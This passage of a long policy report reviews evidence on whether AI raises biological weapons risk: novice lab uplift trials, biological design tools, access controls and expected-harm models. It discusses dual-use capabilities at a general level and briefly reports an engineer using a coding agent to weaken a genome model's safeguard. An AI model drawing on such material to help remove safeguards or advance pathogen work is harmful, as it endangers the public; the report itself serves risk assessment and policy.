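| Measuring RNA (extra) | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5% | 7% |

The last row shows the main outcome, which the researchers had specified in advance. The result rests on four people in the AI group and five in the other. None of the single-task differences was statistically significant, though the difference for growing cells came close. People with AI also succeeded at that task about six days earlier and with fewer attempts. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, 80 per cent of those with AI grew the cells, compared with 63 per cent of those without. That difference is statistically significant, but the comparison excludes people who dropped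 out, and the researchers did not adjust for making several comparisons.

### Why 76 people per group were too few

If AI doubled the completion rate from 6 per cent to 12 per cent, groups of 76 would average about five successes without AI and nine with it. Numbers that small vary a lot by chance, so the AI group would do no better than the other about one time in eight. By the usual standard, a difference would have to reach about nine percentage points to be statistically significant, but the true difference would be only six.

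Statistical power is the chance that a trial will detect an effect that really exists. Researchers usually aim for at least 80 per cent. The number of people they need in each group is roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the true success rates in the two groups, 1.96 limits false alarms to 5 per cent and 0.84 sets the power at 80 per cent. For rates of 0.06 and 0.12, this is 7.84 × 0.162 ÷ 0.0036, or about 350 people per group. Hong and colleagues used a test that looks only for improvement and not for harm, which would bring the number down to about 280. They had little more than a quarter of that.

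The paper estimates that the trial had about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completion, which would have raised the completion rate from 6.6 to about 12 per cent. It had a 73 per cent chance of detecting a tripling, which would have raised the rate to about 17 per cent. The result is therefore fair evidence that mid-2025 models did not give novices a very large advantage over eight weeks, but weak evidence that they gave none.

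The trial was small because the researchers expected more participants to finish. Based on pilot work, they assumed that 19 per cent of the internet-only group and 40 per cent of the AI group would do so, which would have required about 75 people per group. Forecasters also overestimated how many would finish. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* (Parry, Williams and colleagues) surveyed 77 people before the results came out, and the median forecasts were 12 per cent without AI and 27 per cent with it. The 17 virologists, who knew the work best, were the least accurate, forecasting 30 and 40 per cent. Superforecasters, people with a record of accurate prediction, forecast 8 per cent without AI and 16 per cent with it.

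### What the partial results add

To get more from the data, Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in one statistical model that accounted for task difficulty and individual skill. They estimate that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with AI reducing the chance of success by about a quarter, making no difference, or multiplying it by more than two and a half. The model gives an 86 per cent probability that AI helped at all.

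The 1.42-fold estimate for a typical task is probably the best single measure of how much AI helps novices in a laboratory, but the researchers chose the statistical method after seeing how few people had finished. For completing the whole core sequence, the same statistical model gives a 1.32-fold improvement. The uncertainty intervals for both estimates include no effect.

People with AI also tended to get further before they failed. The researchers split the four main laboratory tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of these, a larger share of the AI group reached the step than of the group without AI. Anyone who reaches the fifth step of a task has already passed the first four, so an early lead carries over to later steps and the 21 results are not independent. The most likely explanation is that AI helped people get started, which would matter more to someone with a year than to someone with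 eight weeks.

After learning the results, Parry and colleagues' forecasters expected 7 per cent of the AI group to finish in a repeat of the trial with 2026 models, and 11 per cent in 2030. These forecasts may be too low, since AI has often scored higher on benchmarks than forecasters expected. But if the 2030 forecast is right, a trial would need around 650 people per group to detect the improvement over the 2025 control group's rate. Repeating the trial at the same size would be informative only if AI's effect had become much larger, or if the researchers chose tasks that more novices could finish.

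### Is hands-on skill the barrier?

One reading of the trial is that the need for practical skill still protects us. The models used had outscored most expert virologists on written troubleshooting questions, yet people who used them for eight weeks did no better on the main measure than people who didn't. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, presumably because a video can show how to hold a pipette or what healthy cells look like. Over time, people with AI came to think it was helping them less, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped. Those who used AI most were no more successful at growing cells. If a lack of tacit knowledge explains these results, a chatbot with more biological knowledge may not make much difference.

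Others think the models were not good enough yet. In November 2026, SecureBio and RAND researchers published a closer look at the DNA assembly task, based on participants' notebooks and their conversations with the models. Before handling any DNA, participants had to choose the right pieces from a set and a suitable method for joining them. They did this on a computer, where a model ought to be useful. Of the 60 people with AI who requested materials, 56 asked for the right ones, but only 12 went on to succeed, so it looked as if most had failed at the laboratory bench.

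The notebooks suggest otherwise, according to *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026). Many people requested several pieces, including the right ones, and then used the wrong ones. Of the 65 people in the AI group who failed the task, 17 never requested materials, 31 had the wrong plan (in their final attempts, 27 used the wrong pieces and four used an unsuitable method) and 17 had a workable plan that they could not carry out. Another 12 people had a workable plan and succeeded, which is 41 per cent of the 29 whose approach could have worked.

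The models had often given the wrong advice. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes and handle badly worded questions much better. They expect that a new trial could find more uplift. The 41 per cent is an upper estimate, because people who chose correctly may also have been better at laboratory work. More than half of them still failed. But the finding undermines the simplest version of the first reading. On this task, at least as many people failed because they lacked a correct plan as because they lacked laboratory skill, and a better model could supply the plan.

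In *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, SecureBio scientists Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) divide tacit knowledge into basic technique and expert judgement. They estimate that a beginner can learn the manual techniques within days under supervision or weeks alone, and can learn to follow a procedure and recognise common failures in weeks to months. They estimate that learning to diagnose undocumented failures takes years. They accept that expert judgement is a real obstacle for novices, but argue that the simplest routes to misuse need only the basic skills.

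The trial partly supports Jia and colleagues. In the internet-only group, 55 per cent of participants grew cells without a mentor or AI, although this was thought to depend on skills learned from a mentor. Success rates on the more complex tasks were below 20 per cent in both groups. Participants may have needed more than eight weeks, or those tasks may require more judgement than Jia and colleagues suggest. The trial cannot distinguish between these explanations because it ended while some participants were still improving and had more approaches to try.

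*Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025) argues that safety assessments create a false sense of security when they rely on tacit knowledge as a barrier, because models can put much of the necessary skill into words. It cites a Norwegian ultranationalist who taught himself some difficult chemistry and built a working explosive. Brent and McKelvey also questioned three models from 2024 and judged the guidance accurate enough to help a motivated user recover a live virus. The Norwegian case shows that a determined amateur can succeed at demanding chemistry, but living cells can die for reasons that a beginner may not notice. The conversations show what the models could explain, and the 2025 trial suggests that a good explanation may not be enough.

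AISI's own laboratory results point towards more uplift. AISI says that novices in its internal studies could succeed at hard laboratory tasks when they had access to a model, and that those who used the model more were more likely to succeed. Hong and colleagues found no such relationship. Heavy users in AISI's studies may have been more persistent people who would have done better anyway. The findings could be important, but outsiders cannot weigh them properly because AISI has not published the size of the studies, the tasks, the success rates or any result for people without AI.

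On balance, the second reading has become more plausible since the trial was published. Practical skill was clearly a barrier for many participants, but so was bad advice, and models have improved since. Nobody has yet shown that 2026 models help more novices complete the laboratory work, which would be needed to settle the argument.

### Who and what remain untested

Trials have tested novices on computers, novices in laboratories and experts on written tasks, but no published controlled trial has tested trained biologists doing laboratory work with and without a current model. This is the most important gap, because trained biologists can ask better questions and recognise bad advice, so they are likely to get more from the same model. They also start much closer to being able to do harm. If AI does become dangerous, the effect may well appear first among trained people, and trials with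 novices would detect it late.

Some evidence suggests that models can contribute at this level. According to OpenAI's *Measuring AI's capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025), GPT-5 devised changes that made a standard DNA procedure 79 times as efficient. This figure measures the improvement in the procedure, not how much better a scientist would do with GPT-5 than with a search engine.

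Laboratory trials have rarely included teams or people between the two extremes, such as biology graduates and laboratory technicians. Participants in the 2025 trial had a working laboratory and the right materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain, and they did not have to use the product of one task in the next. These simplifications make success easier than it would be in reality, although the eight-week limit and the ban on outside help make it harder.

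Automation may change which skills are worth testing. *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner, November 2026) describes a system at Shanghai Jiao Tong University in which AI agents turn a written request into an experiment and run the equipment. A user of such a laboratory would need less manual skill. People still built the system, prepared its materials and dealt with breakdowns, and the demonstrations involved only DNA and RNA, not living cells. The study did not test novices, so it gives no estimate of uplift.

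One reason for these gaps is that trials are slow, while developers often have only days or weeks between finishing a model and releasing it. METR (2026), an AI evaluation organisation with a co-author on the 153-person trial, reports that the trial took four people more than a year to prepare and run, and that developers launched four new frontier models while it was under way. The trial cost $1.9 million, which is comparable to some leading benchmarks. METR puts the cost of LAB-Bench at $2.9 million and the Virology Capabilities Test at about $0.4 million.

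METR thinks the shortage of people who can run such trials is a bigger obstacle than money. It proposes large trials about every six months, with benchmarks covering models released in between. Once a team has recruited its participants, adding another model costs little. Trials with experts would be harder because there are fewer experts to recruit, success in original research is difficult to define, and the work needs closer supervision. METR wants researchers to start piloting expert trials now.

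## What is known about AI tools built for biology?

Governments know much less about biological AI tools than about chatbots. Researchers use these specialised models to predict and design proteins, genes and whole genomes. Finding out for certain whether a tool could design a dangerous organism might require making that organism, so assessors mostly rely on what developers have published. The published work shows rapid progress, and most of the leading tools are free to download. Researchers have used AI to design working viruses that infect bacteria, but nobody has published an AI-designed virus that infects people.

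### What the tools do

Proteins carry out most of the functions of living cells, and what a protein can do depends largely on the shape it folds into. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts this shape from the order of the protein's building blocks. Its developers trained it on about 200,000 protein structures that scientists had worked out by experiment, according to *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025), an expert study by the US National Academies.

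With a protein design tool, a researcher specifies what a protein should do, such as attach to a particular molecule, and the tool proposes sequences that might do it. Chan and colleagues report that AlphaProteo, also from Google DeepMind, designed proteins that attached to seven targets 3 to 300 times as strongly as those from earlier methods.

Genome models treat DNA as a kind of text. One such model, Evo 2, was trained on about nine trillion letters of DNA from all the main branches of life. It can estimate the effect of a mutation or write long new stretches of sequence.

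Many designs from AI tools built for biology fail in the wet lab, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that the tools can still speed up research, because testing their designs is much faster than devising designs by hand.

### How they differ from chatbots

Biological tools are harder to use than chatbots, and in 2024 Halstead thought novices were unlikely to succeed with them. But the tools can be cheap to build. Righetti, Lukosiute and Black, in *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, report that three graduate students took four months to build Boltz-1, an open-source model as accurate as AlphaFold 3. They estimate that AlphaFold 2 cost about $1 million to train at 2021 prices and might cost as little as $50,000 on 2026 hardware. AlphaFold 2 also relied on data from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that took scientists decades and about $12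 billion to build.

Most leading chatbots run on their developers' computers, so the developer can refuse a request, watch for misuse or withdraw the model. Biologists have a strong tradition of sharing their tools, and Halstead found that anyone could download and modify the vast majority of the most advanced biological tools, after which nobody can recall them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a survey in which only 3 per cent of 375 biological tools had any safeguards.

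Developers cannot simply copy chatbot safeguards into protein and genome models. Chatbot users make requests in words, which may reveal what they want, but a protein or genome model usually receives only biological data. Chan and colleagues point out that such a model has no representation of the user's intent, so it has no basis for refusing.

### Why the usual tests do not fit

Developers often test chatbots by red-teaming, which means trying to make a model produce something harmful. Testers usually look for information that experts already have, so a successful test creates no new dangerous knowledge. A successful test of a biological tool, however, might produce a design for a virus that nobody had thought of. To find out whether the design worked, someone would have to build the virus and study it, which Halstead considers too dangerous and too costly.

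Uplift trials have a related problem. Researchers can check whether a novice has completed a standard laboratory task because they know what success looks like. The main worry about biological tools is that a skilled team could use them to do something nobody has done before, and researchers would have no known result to check against. They could set a harmless version of the task, using viruses that infect only bacteria, but success there might not carry over to viruses that infect people.

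Some tests run entirely on a computer, such as checking how well a tool predicts properties that laboratories have already measured. Chan and colleagues warn that a model can pass some of these tests by using simple statistical features, such as sequence length, without capturing any of the biology.

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), a UK think tank, advised the government against relying on model evaluations for now. Smith, Rose and colleagues, in *How the UK Government should address the misuse risk*, recommended regular reviews of the scientific literature, combined with interviews or other consultation with experts. They also wanted research into safeguards and voluntary guidelines for developers. They thought nobody yet understood the risks well enough to write regulations with the right scope.

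### Assessing tools from the literature

In the literature-based assessment Halstead describes, assessors first list the capabilities that would be dangerous and judge how much risk each would create. They then search published papers for evidence that any released tool has them, and repeat the exercise as new tools appear. Because they look only for what is already public, they create no new hazard. A list of the most dangerous tools could still help an attacker, so Halstead would not publish the results in full.

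The method is limited by what developers choose to measure and publish. If a university team never checked whether its tool could help someone make a virus more harmful, the literature may contain no sign of the problem. Assessors may also miss tools that companies or militaries keep to themselves. A worrying published result is therefore stronger evidence of risk than the lack of one is of safety.

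RAND Europe and CLTR published the main example, the Global Risk Index for AI-enabled Biological Tools, in September 2025. According to Zakaria (2026), in *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, the team defined eight categories of tool, including protein engineering, genome design, vaccine design and automated experiments. It found 1,131 tools and picked 57 of the most advanced for detailed assessment. Chan and colleagues give the total as 1,107 but agree on the 57. The team scored each tool on its misuse-relevant capabilities, and on its maturity and availability, then combined these scores into a single rating.

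RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* rated 13 of the 57 advanced tools Red, meaning high concern. Several of the Red tools could help with tasks such as predicting which mutations might let a virus escape immunity. Another 15 were rated Amber, which calls for case-by-case follow-up, and the remaining 29 needed no immediate action. The Red share of 23 per cent applies only to these advanced tools. The share among all biological tools is probably much lower, but the researchers did not score the others in the same detail.

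Of the 57 tools, 82.5 per cent had at least one open component, and eight of the 13 Red tools were fully open source. Availability counted towards the rating, which made open tools more likely to be Red, so the second figure doesn't show that developers are especially careless with dangerous tools. The team found no correlation between capability alone and access, which suggests that developers of the more dangerous tools were no more cautious than others about releasing them.

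An index like this goes out of date quickly. Developers released almost as many tools in 2023 and 2024 as in the previous four years combined, and most of the 57 were less than 18 months old when the team studied them. RAND is now building an observatory that will search for new tools automatically and use a language model to sort them for expert review. It will publish summaries and share the details with trusted government users. Developers will also get a calculator for assessing their own tools, although the results will depend on them answering honestly.

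Zakaria also recommends urgent in-depth testing of the priority tools, including red-teaming, which Halstead and CLTR had treated as impractical. The index makes these positions easier to reconcile, because a government laboratory could examine 13 tools in private using only computer-based tests, whereas red-teaming more than a thousand was never realistic.

### What the National Academies judged possible

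The National Academies study, published in March 2025, also relied largely on published work. Its expert committee judged that existing tools could design simple molecules, including toxins, although someone would still have to make and test them. It judged the tools much less useful for making an existing pathogen more harmful, because nobody could reliably predict the effect of the changes. It concluded that they could not do the hardest task it considered, designing a virus from scratch.

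The committee's main explanation was a lack of data. During the COVID-19 pandemic, laboratories deposited more than 15 million virus sequences in one shared database, but researchers had measured how the virus behaved for only a small fraction of these sequences. Without such measurements, a model cannot learn which changes in a sequence matter. Even good data may not be enough. Scientists have unusually rich data on a family of harmless viruses used in gene therapy, yet they still have to generate many designs and test them over several rounds. The committee also said that viral evolution may be too chaotic for any model to predict.

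Later work has made part of the third judgement out of date. In August 2026, *Science* published a Stanford University study in which researchers used Evo models to design complete genomes for bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria. According to Zhang Mengran (2026), in the Chinese newspaper *Science and Technology Daily*, the researchers started from a well-studied natural virus and generated hundreds of candidates, 16 of which worked. Some could infect bacteria that had become resistant to the natural version. Kovac notes in *AI just created a virus not found in nature* that this could lead to treatments for infections that antibiotics no longer cure.

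AI tools can now design a self-replicating organism "such as a virus", which the Academies had stated was beyond the tools available when they wrote. Their formal conclusion covered only agents that could cause an epidemic or pandemic, and it still holds. As of September 2026, Chan and colleagues knew of no published study in which AI had designed a new human pathogen that worked in the laboratory.

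It is hard to say how far the bacteriophage result reduces the remaining gap. The Stanford team started from a small and unusually well understood virus, and most of the candidates failed. The researchers could also test hundreds of designs safely, since bacteria are easy to grow. Nobody could test whether a virus spreads between people in the same way. However, the work first appeared in 2025, the same year as the Academies' report, so at least one of the committee's judgements was out of date in less than a year.

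The judgement about existing pathogens has held up better. Chan and colleagues describe a study in which AI helped researchers design and test more stable versions of a single viral protein. Stability is one property that a laboratory can measure directly, whereas how a whole virus spreads and how ill it makes people depend on many interacting parts of the virus and its host.

The committee listed four developments that governments should watch for:

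- accurate prediction of how easily a pathogen spreads and causes disease
- AI design of infectious agents that can fully replicate
- designs that need little or no laboratory testing
- better automated laboratories run by AI

The Stanford study meets a literal reading of the second, although only for viruses that infect bacteria. There has also been progress on the fourth. Chan and colleagues describe a system in which AI agents controlled a two-armed robot that grew cells about as well as people do by hand. On the published evidence, the other two are not yet achievable. In August 2026, the researcher who led a RAND plan for preventing AI-enabled attacks similarly told Axios, in *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026), that "most dangerous thresholds have not yet been crossed".

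### When an AI agent operates the tool

The Academies' study excluded chatbots, but agents based on the same models can now do some of the design work. Chan and colleagues report that Anthropic's Claude designed new proteins by itself and that laboratory tests confirmed they worked. They also describe CRISPR-GPT, a system of AI agents that helped junior researchers plan and carry out successful gene-editing experiments.

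*Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* (Lee, Worland and colleagues, 2026) reports RAND's test of seven agents on choosing and operating tools, and recommends testing whether agents can also produce good designs. SecureBio's *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks* compares agents with PhD biologists who could program. The agents matched or beat the biologists on well-documented technical procedures, but had mixed results on tasks that needed biological creativity. They could not complete the whole process by themselves.

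Righetti and colleagues argue that, besides operating tools, agents could affect the risk by helping people modify existing tools or build new ones, since both are largely programming tasks. In March 2026 one of them, an AI engineer with no background in biology, used a coding agent to weaken a safeguard on a published genome model in a weekend. The group judged the added risk low because other public models were already more capable. The Frontier Model Forum warns that agents may also become able to reproduce some of what a restricted tool does, which would make restricting individual tools less effective.

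Agents further blur the line between the two kinds of AI because they help experts as well as novices: an expert with an agent can try many more designs. Agents also change who can use a tool, so an assessment such as the risk index can become outdated even if the tool itself hasn't changed.

No one knows how much these tools help a would-be attacker. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found little research on how much a chat interface makes them easier to use. As with chatbots, trained biologists may gain more than novices at first, because they are better at judging and testing designs.

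Developers that host AI agents have a new opportunity to detect misuse, because they can see which tools an agent calls and what code it writes, even if the biological tool itself has no safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum recommends monitoring this activity separately from ordinary chat, because the warning signs may be spread over many steps. Developers cannot monitor an open-weight model running on someone's own computer in this way.

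### Why most tools fall outside the rules

Rules for general-purpose models often apply only above a certain amount of training compute. A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, set a reporting threshold of 10²³ operations for models trained mainly on biological data. In 2024, Halstead knew of only three models above it. At that time, no biological tool had reached the EU AI Act's threshold for presuming systemic risk, which is a hundred times higher. Righetti and colleagues cite an estimate that training compute for leading biological tools is growing two- to fourfold a year. At that rate, a tool at the US threshold would take about three to seven years to reach the EU one.

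Compute is a less reliable sign of danger for biological tools than for chatbots, so lowering the threshold would not solve the problem. A small model built for one harmful task could be more dangerous than a large one that predicts protein shapes. Halstead also doubted that many biological tools would count as general-purpose under the Act.

UK or EU rules would also cover only some of the developers, because the tools in the risk index came from 76 countries, and even the 57 most advanced came from 24. Voluntary commitments have not made up for this. More than 100 researchers endorsed a pledge to test models for biosecurity risks before release, but developers did so for fewer than 2.5 per cent of releases, according to a figure that Righetti and colleagues cite. Many of the untested tools probably posed little risk, but nobody can be sure which ones without testing them.

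### Controlling access to tools or data

*From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a study of UK AI regulation, sets out two options. The government could identify the riskiest tools, require their developers to assess them and allow unrestricted access only to researchers with relevant expertise. Alternatively, it could accept that capable tools will be widely available and strengthen society's defences.

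The first option is a form of managed access. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's (NTI's) *Safeguarding Against Global Catastrophe* presents a framework in which developers assign each tool a risk level, offer different levels of access and check that users are legitimate. Low-risk tools could stay open. NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026) points to services that already let people use a model without downloading it. Chan and colleagues consider access the most important control, because developers can monitor use, screen outputs and withdraw a model only if they still control it.

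Many scientists object to such restrictions because research depends on open tools. Other researchers need to inspect a model to check its results, and they often improve it or adapt it to diseases its developers never considered. Vetting takes time and may favour well-known institutions over small laboratories or researchers in poorer countries. During the COVID-19 pandemic, scientists used protein models to predict how the virus would change and to develop vaccines and treatments faster. Axios notes that the RAND plan would restrict some of the tools and data behind current medical advances.

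Boltz-1 is the basis for a more practical objection. If three students can match a leading company's model in four months, restricting one tool may only delay access to what it can do. The delay could still be useful if governments used it to improve their defences, but the restriction would hinder legitimate researchers immediately.

Controls on data might last longer, since laboratory measurements are much harder to reproduce than software. Some developers already leave data on dangerous viruses out of their training sets, and the Stanford team supports this. Leaving data out offers limited protection when the data are public, because someone else can add them back. Righetti and colleagues therefore favour protecting new datasets before anyone publishes them. They cite a 2026 proposal by Bloomfield and colleagues for tiered "Biosecurity Data Levels", under which researchers would have to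 prove their identity and get their project approved before using the most worrying datasets.

Restricting a few new datasets would affect far fewer scientists than restricting popular tools, so on present evidence it seems the better option. But the measurements that would help someone make a virus more dangerous are often the ones vaccine developers need. The approach also assumes that the most harmful capabilities depend on data that do not yet exist or are not yet public. Righetti and colleagues think a shortage of data may be a strong barrier, but they are not certain, and its strength may vary from one biological problem to another.

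The National Academies proposed that governments watch for specific developments, such as a new kind of dataset, and decide on controls if they appear. *The "If-Then" Approach to AI Biosecurity* (2025) describes this as an alternative to blanket restrictions based on hypothetical risks. Researchers would keep their freedom until there was a concrete reason to limit it. Officials would have to define the triggers precisely and notice when a tool had met one. For example, the Academies' warning sign, a model that predicts how pathogens spread "with high accuracy", would need a numerical threshold before a regulator could use it.

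## How are test results and threat reports turned into estimates of risk?

A regulator who learns that a new model has crossed a warning threshold still has to judge how much harm could follow. Analysts usually estimate how many people would attempt an attack, how likely each is to succeed and how much damage a successful attack would do, then multiply the three figures. Two detailed public estimates suggest that AI able to match or replace expert laboratory advice would raise the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic from a few tenths of 1 per cent or less to between 1 and 1.5 per cent. The true figures could easily be ten times higher or lower.

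### Attempts, success and damage

In its simplest form the calculation is

expected harm per year = number of attempts × chance that each succeeds × damage from a success

AI can change any of the three factors. A chatbot that makes the work look achievable may lead more people to try. Better laboratory advice may help more of them succeed, and a biological AI tool may make a successful attack worse. AI could also reduce the harm, for example by helping doctors spot an outbreak sooner or by speeding up vaccine development.

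The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose ten people a year try to start an epidemic, each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of succeeding, and a success kills 50,000 people. Expected harm is 10 × 0.001 × 50,000, or 500 deaths a year. That is an average, and in about 99 years out of 100 nobody would die. Suppose AI then raises the number of attempts to 15, the chance of success to 2 in 1,000 and the number of deaths to 60,000. Expected harm rises to 1,800 deaths a year, so the marginal risk from AI is 1,300 deaths a year. The total is 3.6 times what it was, although no single factor has more than doubled.

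Errors multiply too. Suppose each of the three original figures could be three times too high or three times too low. If all of them were too high, the true answer would be 500 ÷ 27, or about 19 deaths a year. If all were too low, it would be 500 × 27, or 13,500. Unrelated errors seldom all point the same way, so the likely range is narrower than that. When each factor could be wrong by a multiple f, and the errors are independent, the product could be wrong by a multiple of roughly

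exp(√(Σ (ln f)²))

If three factors could each be wrong by a multiple of three, the combined uncertainty is a multiple of 6.7, which gives a range of about 75 to 3,350 deaths a year. The top of that range is still 45 times the bottom, and few figures in this field are known to within a multiple of three.

### A model of lone attackers

*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025), a report from the research non-profit Centre for the Governance of AI, applies this formula to one kind of attack. It considers individuals or groups of up to five people, acting without direction from a state or terrorist organisation, who engineer a virus and start an epidemic that kills more than 10,000 people within three years. Righetti chose these attackers partly because they are among the least likely to succeed today, so AI has more room to improve their chances. The model excludes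 states, larger groups and agents that do not spread between people, so Righetti suggests treating its results as a lower bound on total biological risk.

The model compares the risk without new AI capabilities to the risk if AI became both a laboratory coach and a planning coach. Righetti defines the AI scenario by two test results. A randomised trial would have to find that AI enabled an additional 10 per cent of science graduates to make a virus of a specified complexity, and a panel of experts would have to judge that AI had helped people write a "satisfactory" attack plan. Nobody has published a trial that meets the first condition. The largest trial so far found no increase in the share of novices who finished the laboratory work, although it used mid-2025 models. The higher risk figures therefore estimate the risk if AI reached that level, not the risk today.

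Righetti based the inputs on past cases, comparisons with rare events in other fields, interviews with specialists and a forecasting survey. Two of these inputs change when AI acts as a coach.

| Group | Size | Able to make the virus: now → with AI | Would try in a given year, per million: now → with AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Laboratory biologists with PhDs | 150,000 | 20% → 40% | 0.3 → 0.3 |
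| Graduates in science, technology, engineering or mathematics | 20 million | 1% → 11% | 0.03 → 0.06 |
| Other people | 200 million | 0.1% → 1% | 0.01 → 0.02 |

The remaining inputs are the same in both scenarios: the share of people who would be caught or stopped, the chance that a released virus "takes off" into an epidemic (about 20 per cent) and the deaths that would follow (about 2.5 million). The increase would be larger if AI also helped people avoid detection or made the virus more dangerous. In a further scenario, where AI helps identify new viruses with epidemic potential, Righetti's central estimate rises to 50,000 expected deaths a year.

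Righetti combined the inputs using a Monte Carlo simulation. A computer picks a random value for each input from its plausible range, multiplies the values together, and repeats this many times. The 50th percentile is the middle result, and 90 per cent of the results lie between the 5th and 95th percentiles. Six subject experts and five superforecasters then reviewed the analysis and gave their own estimates. The table shows the median of their answers for each percentile.

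| | 5th percentile | 50th percentile | 95th percentile |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Chance of an epidemic per year** | | | |
| Righetti, now | 0.02% | 0.15% | 1.4% |
| Righetti, with AI coach | 0.15% | 1.0% | 13% |
| Reviewers, now | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% |
| Reviewers, with AI coach | 0.1% | 0.6% | 3.3% |
| **Expected deaths per year** | | | |
| Righetti, now | 146 | 2,000 | 35,000 |
| Righetti, with AI coach | 1,200 | 14,000 | 305,000 |
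| Reviewers, now | 100 | 2,000 | 68,000 |
| Reviewers, with AI coach | 550 | 8,000 | 250,000 |

Multiplying 1 per cent by 2.5 million deaths gives about 25,000, well above the 14,000 in the table. The simulation's middle result is lower because the low end of the range for deaths (100,000) is 25 times smaller than the central value, while the high end (10 million) is only four times larger.

Righetti's ranges with and without AI overlap, but this does not mean that AI might make no difference, because the same uncertain inputs enter both calculations. If very few people want to start an epidemic, for instance, the risk is low in both cases, but AI still multiplies it. The ratio between the two scenarios is therefore much less uncertain than the level of risk. It is about seven in Righetti's central estimates and six in the reviewers'. Much of that ratio comes from how the scenario is defined,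 because assuming that 11 per cent of graduates can make a virus, up from 1 per cent, leads to a large increase in the estimated risk.

### Which inputs matter most

Science graduates account for most of the increase. Among PhD biologists, AI doubles the share who could make the virus and changes nothing else, so their contribution to the risk doubles. Among science graduates, AI multiplies the share who could make it by 11 and the share who would try by two, so their contribution rises 22-fold and they become the largest source of risk.

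This pattern follows from how many people could already do the work. Righetti assumes that a fifth of PhD biologists could, so even perfect coaching could increase the number of capable biologists only fivefold. Trained biologists may well gain more from AI than novices at first, as the previous sections suggested, but there are far fewer of them.

The number of deaths is the most uncertain of the inputs for which the summary table gives a range, with a top value 100 times the bottom. The number of people able to make a virus and avoid being stopped, about 89,000 without new AI, has an 18-fold range, and the chance of take-off has a fourfold range. If ability and take-off vary independently, they would together produce about a 24-fold range in the yearly chance of an epidemic, but Righetti's range is 70-fold. Most of the remaining uncertainty has to come from people's willingness to try,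 which must be about as uncertain as the number who are able.

Benchmarks and uplift trials can improve the estimate of how many people are able to make a virus, but they provide almost no information about how many want to. Righetti's baseline figure for science graduates is equivalent to one person in 33 million trying in a given year, a rate too low for any survey to measure, and the estimate that AI would double it is a judgement about psychology.

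The reviewers gave similar answers, which is some reassurance that Righetti's judgements are not eccentric. But the report they were reviewing contained Righetti's numbers, and people tend to stay near a number they have seen. Eleven people who had not seen those numbers might have disagreed more.

Righetti values the extra 12,000 expected deaths a year at about $100 billion, which matches OpenAI's definition of "severe harm" in the framework it uses to decide on safeguards. The increase would also move this kind of attack into a more serious category under systems such as the UK's National Risk Register, the government's public list of major threats.

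### What experts expected, and when

*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025) reports a survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the survey, described it as the largest study yet of expert views on the subject. According to the institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, participants estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. They then said how their estimate would change if AI models gained certain capabilities or if governments and companies adopted certain safeguards.

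The median expert put the yearly risk of such an epidemic at 0.3 per cent, rising to 1.5 per cent if models had several hypothetical capabilities, including matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. Over ten years, the chance of at least one such epidemic would be about 3 per cent at the lower yearly risk and about 14 per cent at the higher.

Most of the experts expected models to match the virologists only after 2030. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025, at about the time the experts were answering.

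The troubleshooting test result does not establish that the risk is now 1.5 per cent, because the experts' higher figure depended on several capabilities and the test measured only one. An expert asked to imagine AI that matches top virologists may also imagine AI that is more advanced in every other way, and raise the estimate for that reason. The difference between 0.3 and 1.5 per cent therefore does not isolate the effect of any one capability.

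The experts also thought safeguards could undo most of the increase. Their median estimate fell to about 0.4 per cent if screening of synthetic DNA orders was mandatory and the capable models were kept closed and protected against misuse. This is one of the more useful results for policymakers because it compares measures they could adopt. The lower estimate holds only while no equally capable model is free to download.

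Experts have also erred in the opposite direction. The virologists who forecast the results of the 153-person laboratory trial greatly overestimated how many novices with AI would finish. Specialists have therefore underestimated how soon AI would score highly on tests, and overestimated how much that ability would help beginners with laboratory work. These errors would partly cancel out in a risk estimate, but it would be unwise to rely on this.

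In the survey about the trial, Parry and colleagues also asked for forecasts of biological risk. The range of forecasts narrowed notably after respondents saw the trial's results and each other's answers. This suggests that some of the earlier disagreement came from differences in information, which a good experiment can reduce. Respondents may also have moved towards the group's view, which could be wrong.

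The survey and Righetti's model support each other less than their similar results might suggest. The survey covered every human-caused epidemic above 100,000 deaths, while Righetti's model covered only lone attackers but used a lower threshold of 10,000 deaths. The projects also overlapped, because the Forecasting Research Institute helped run Righetti's review.

### What past attacks can show

The historical record is small. Righetti's list includes Rhodesia's chemical and biological programme, which killed hundreds of people in the 1970s, and the letters containing bacterial spores posted in the United States in 2001. The chief suspect in the letter attacks was a scientist at a US government biodefence laboratory. In 2018 German police stopped an extremist in Cologne who had produced a toxin. Aum Shinrikyo spent an estimated $60 million, adjusted for inflation, on weapons of mass destruction,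 so a lack of money does not explain its failure with biological weapons.

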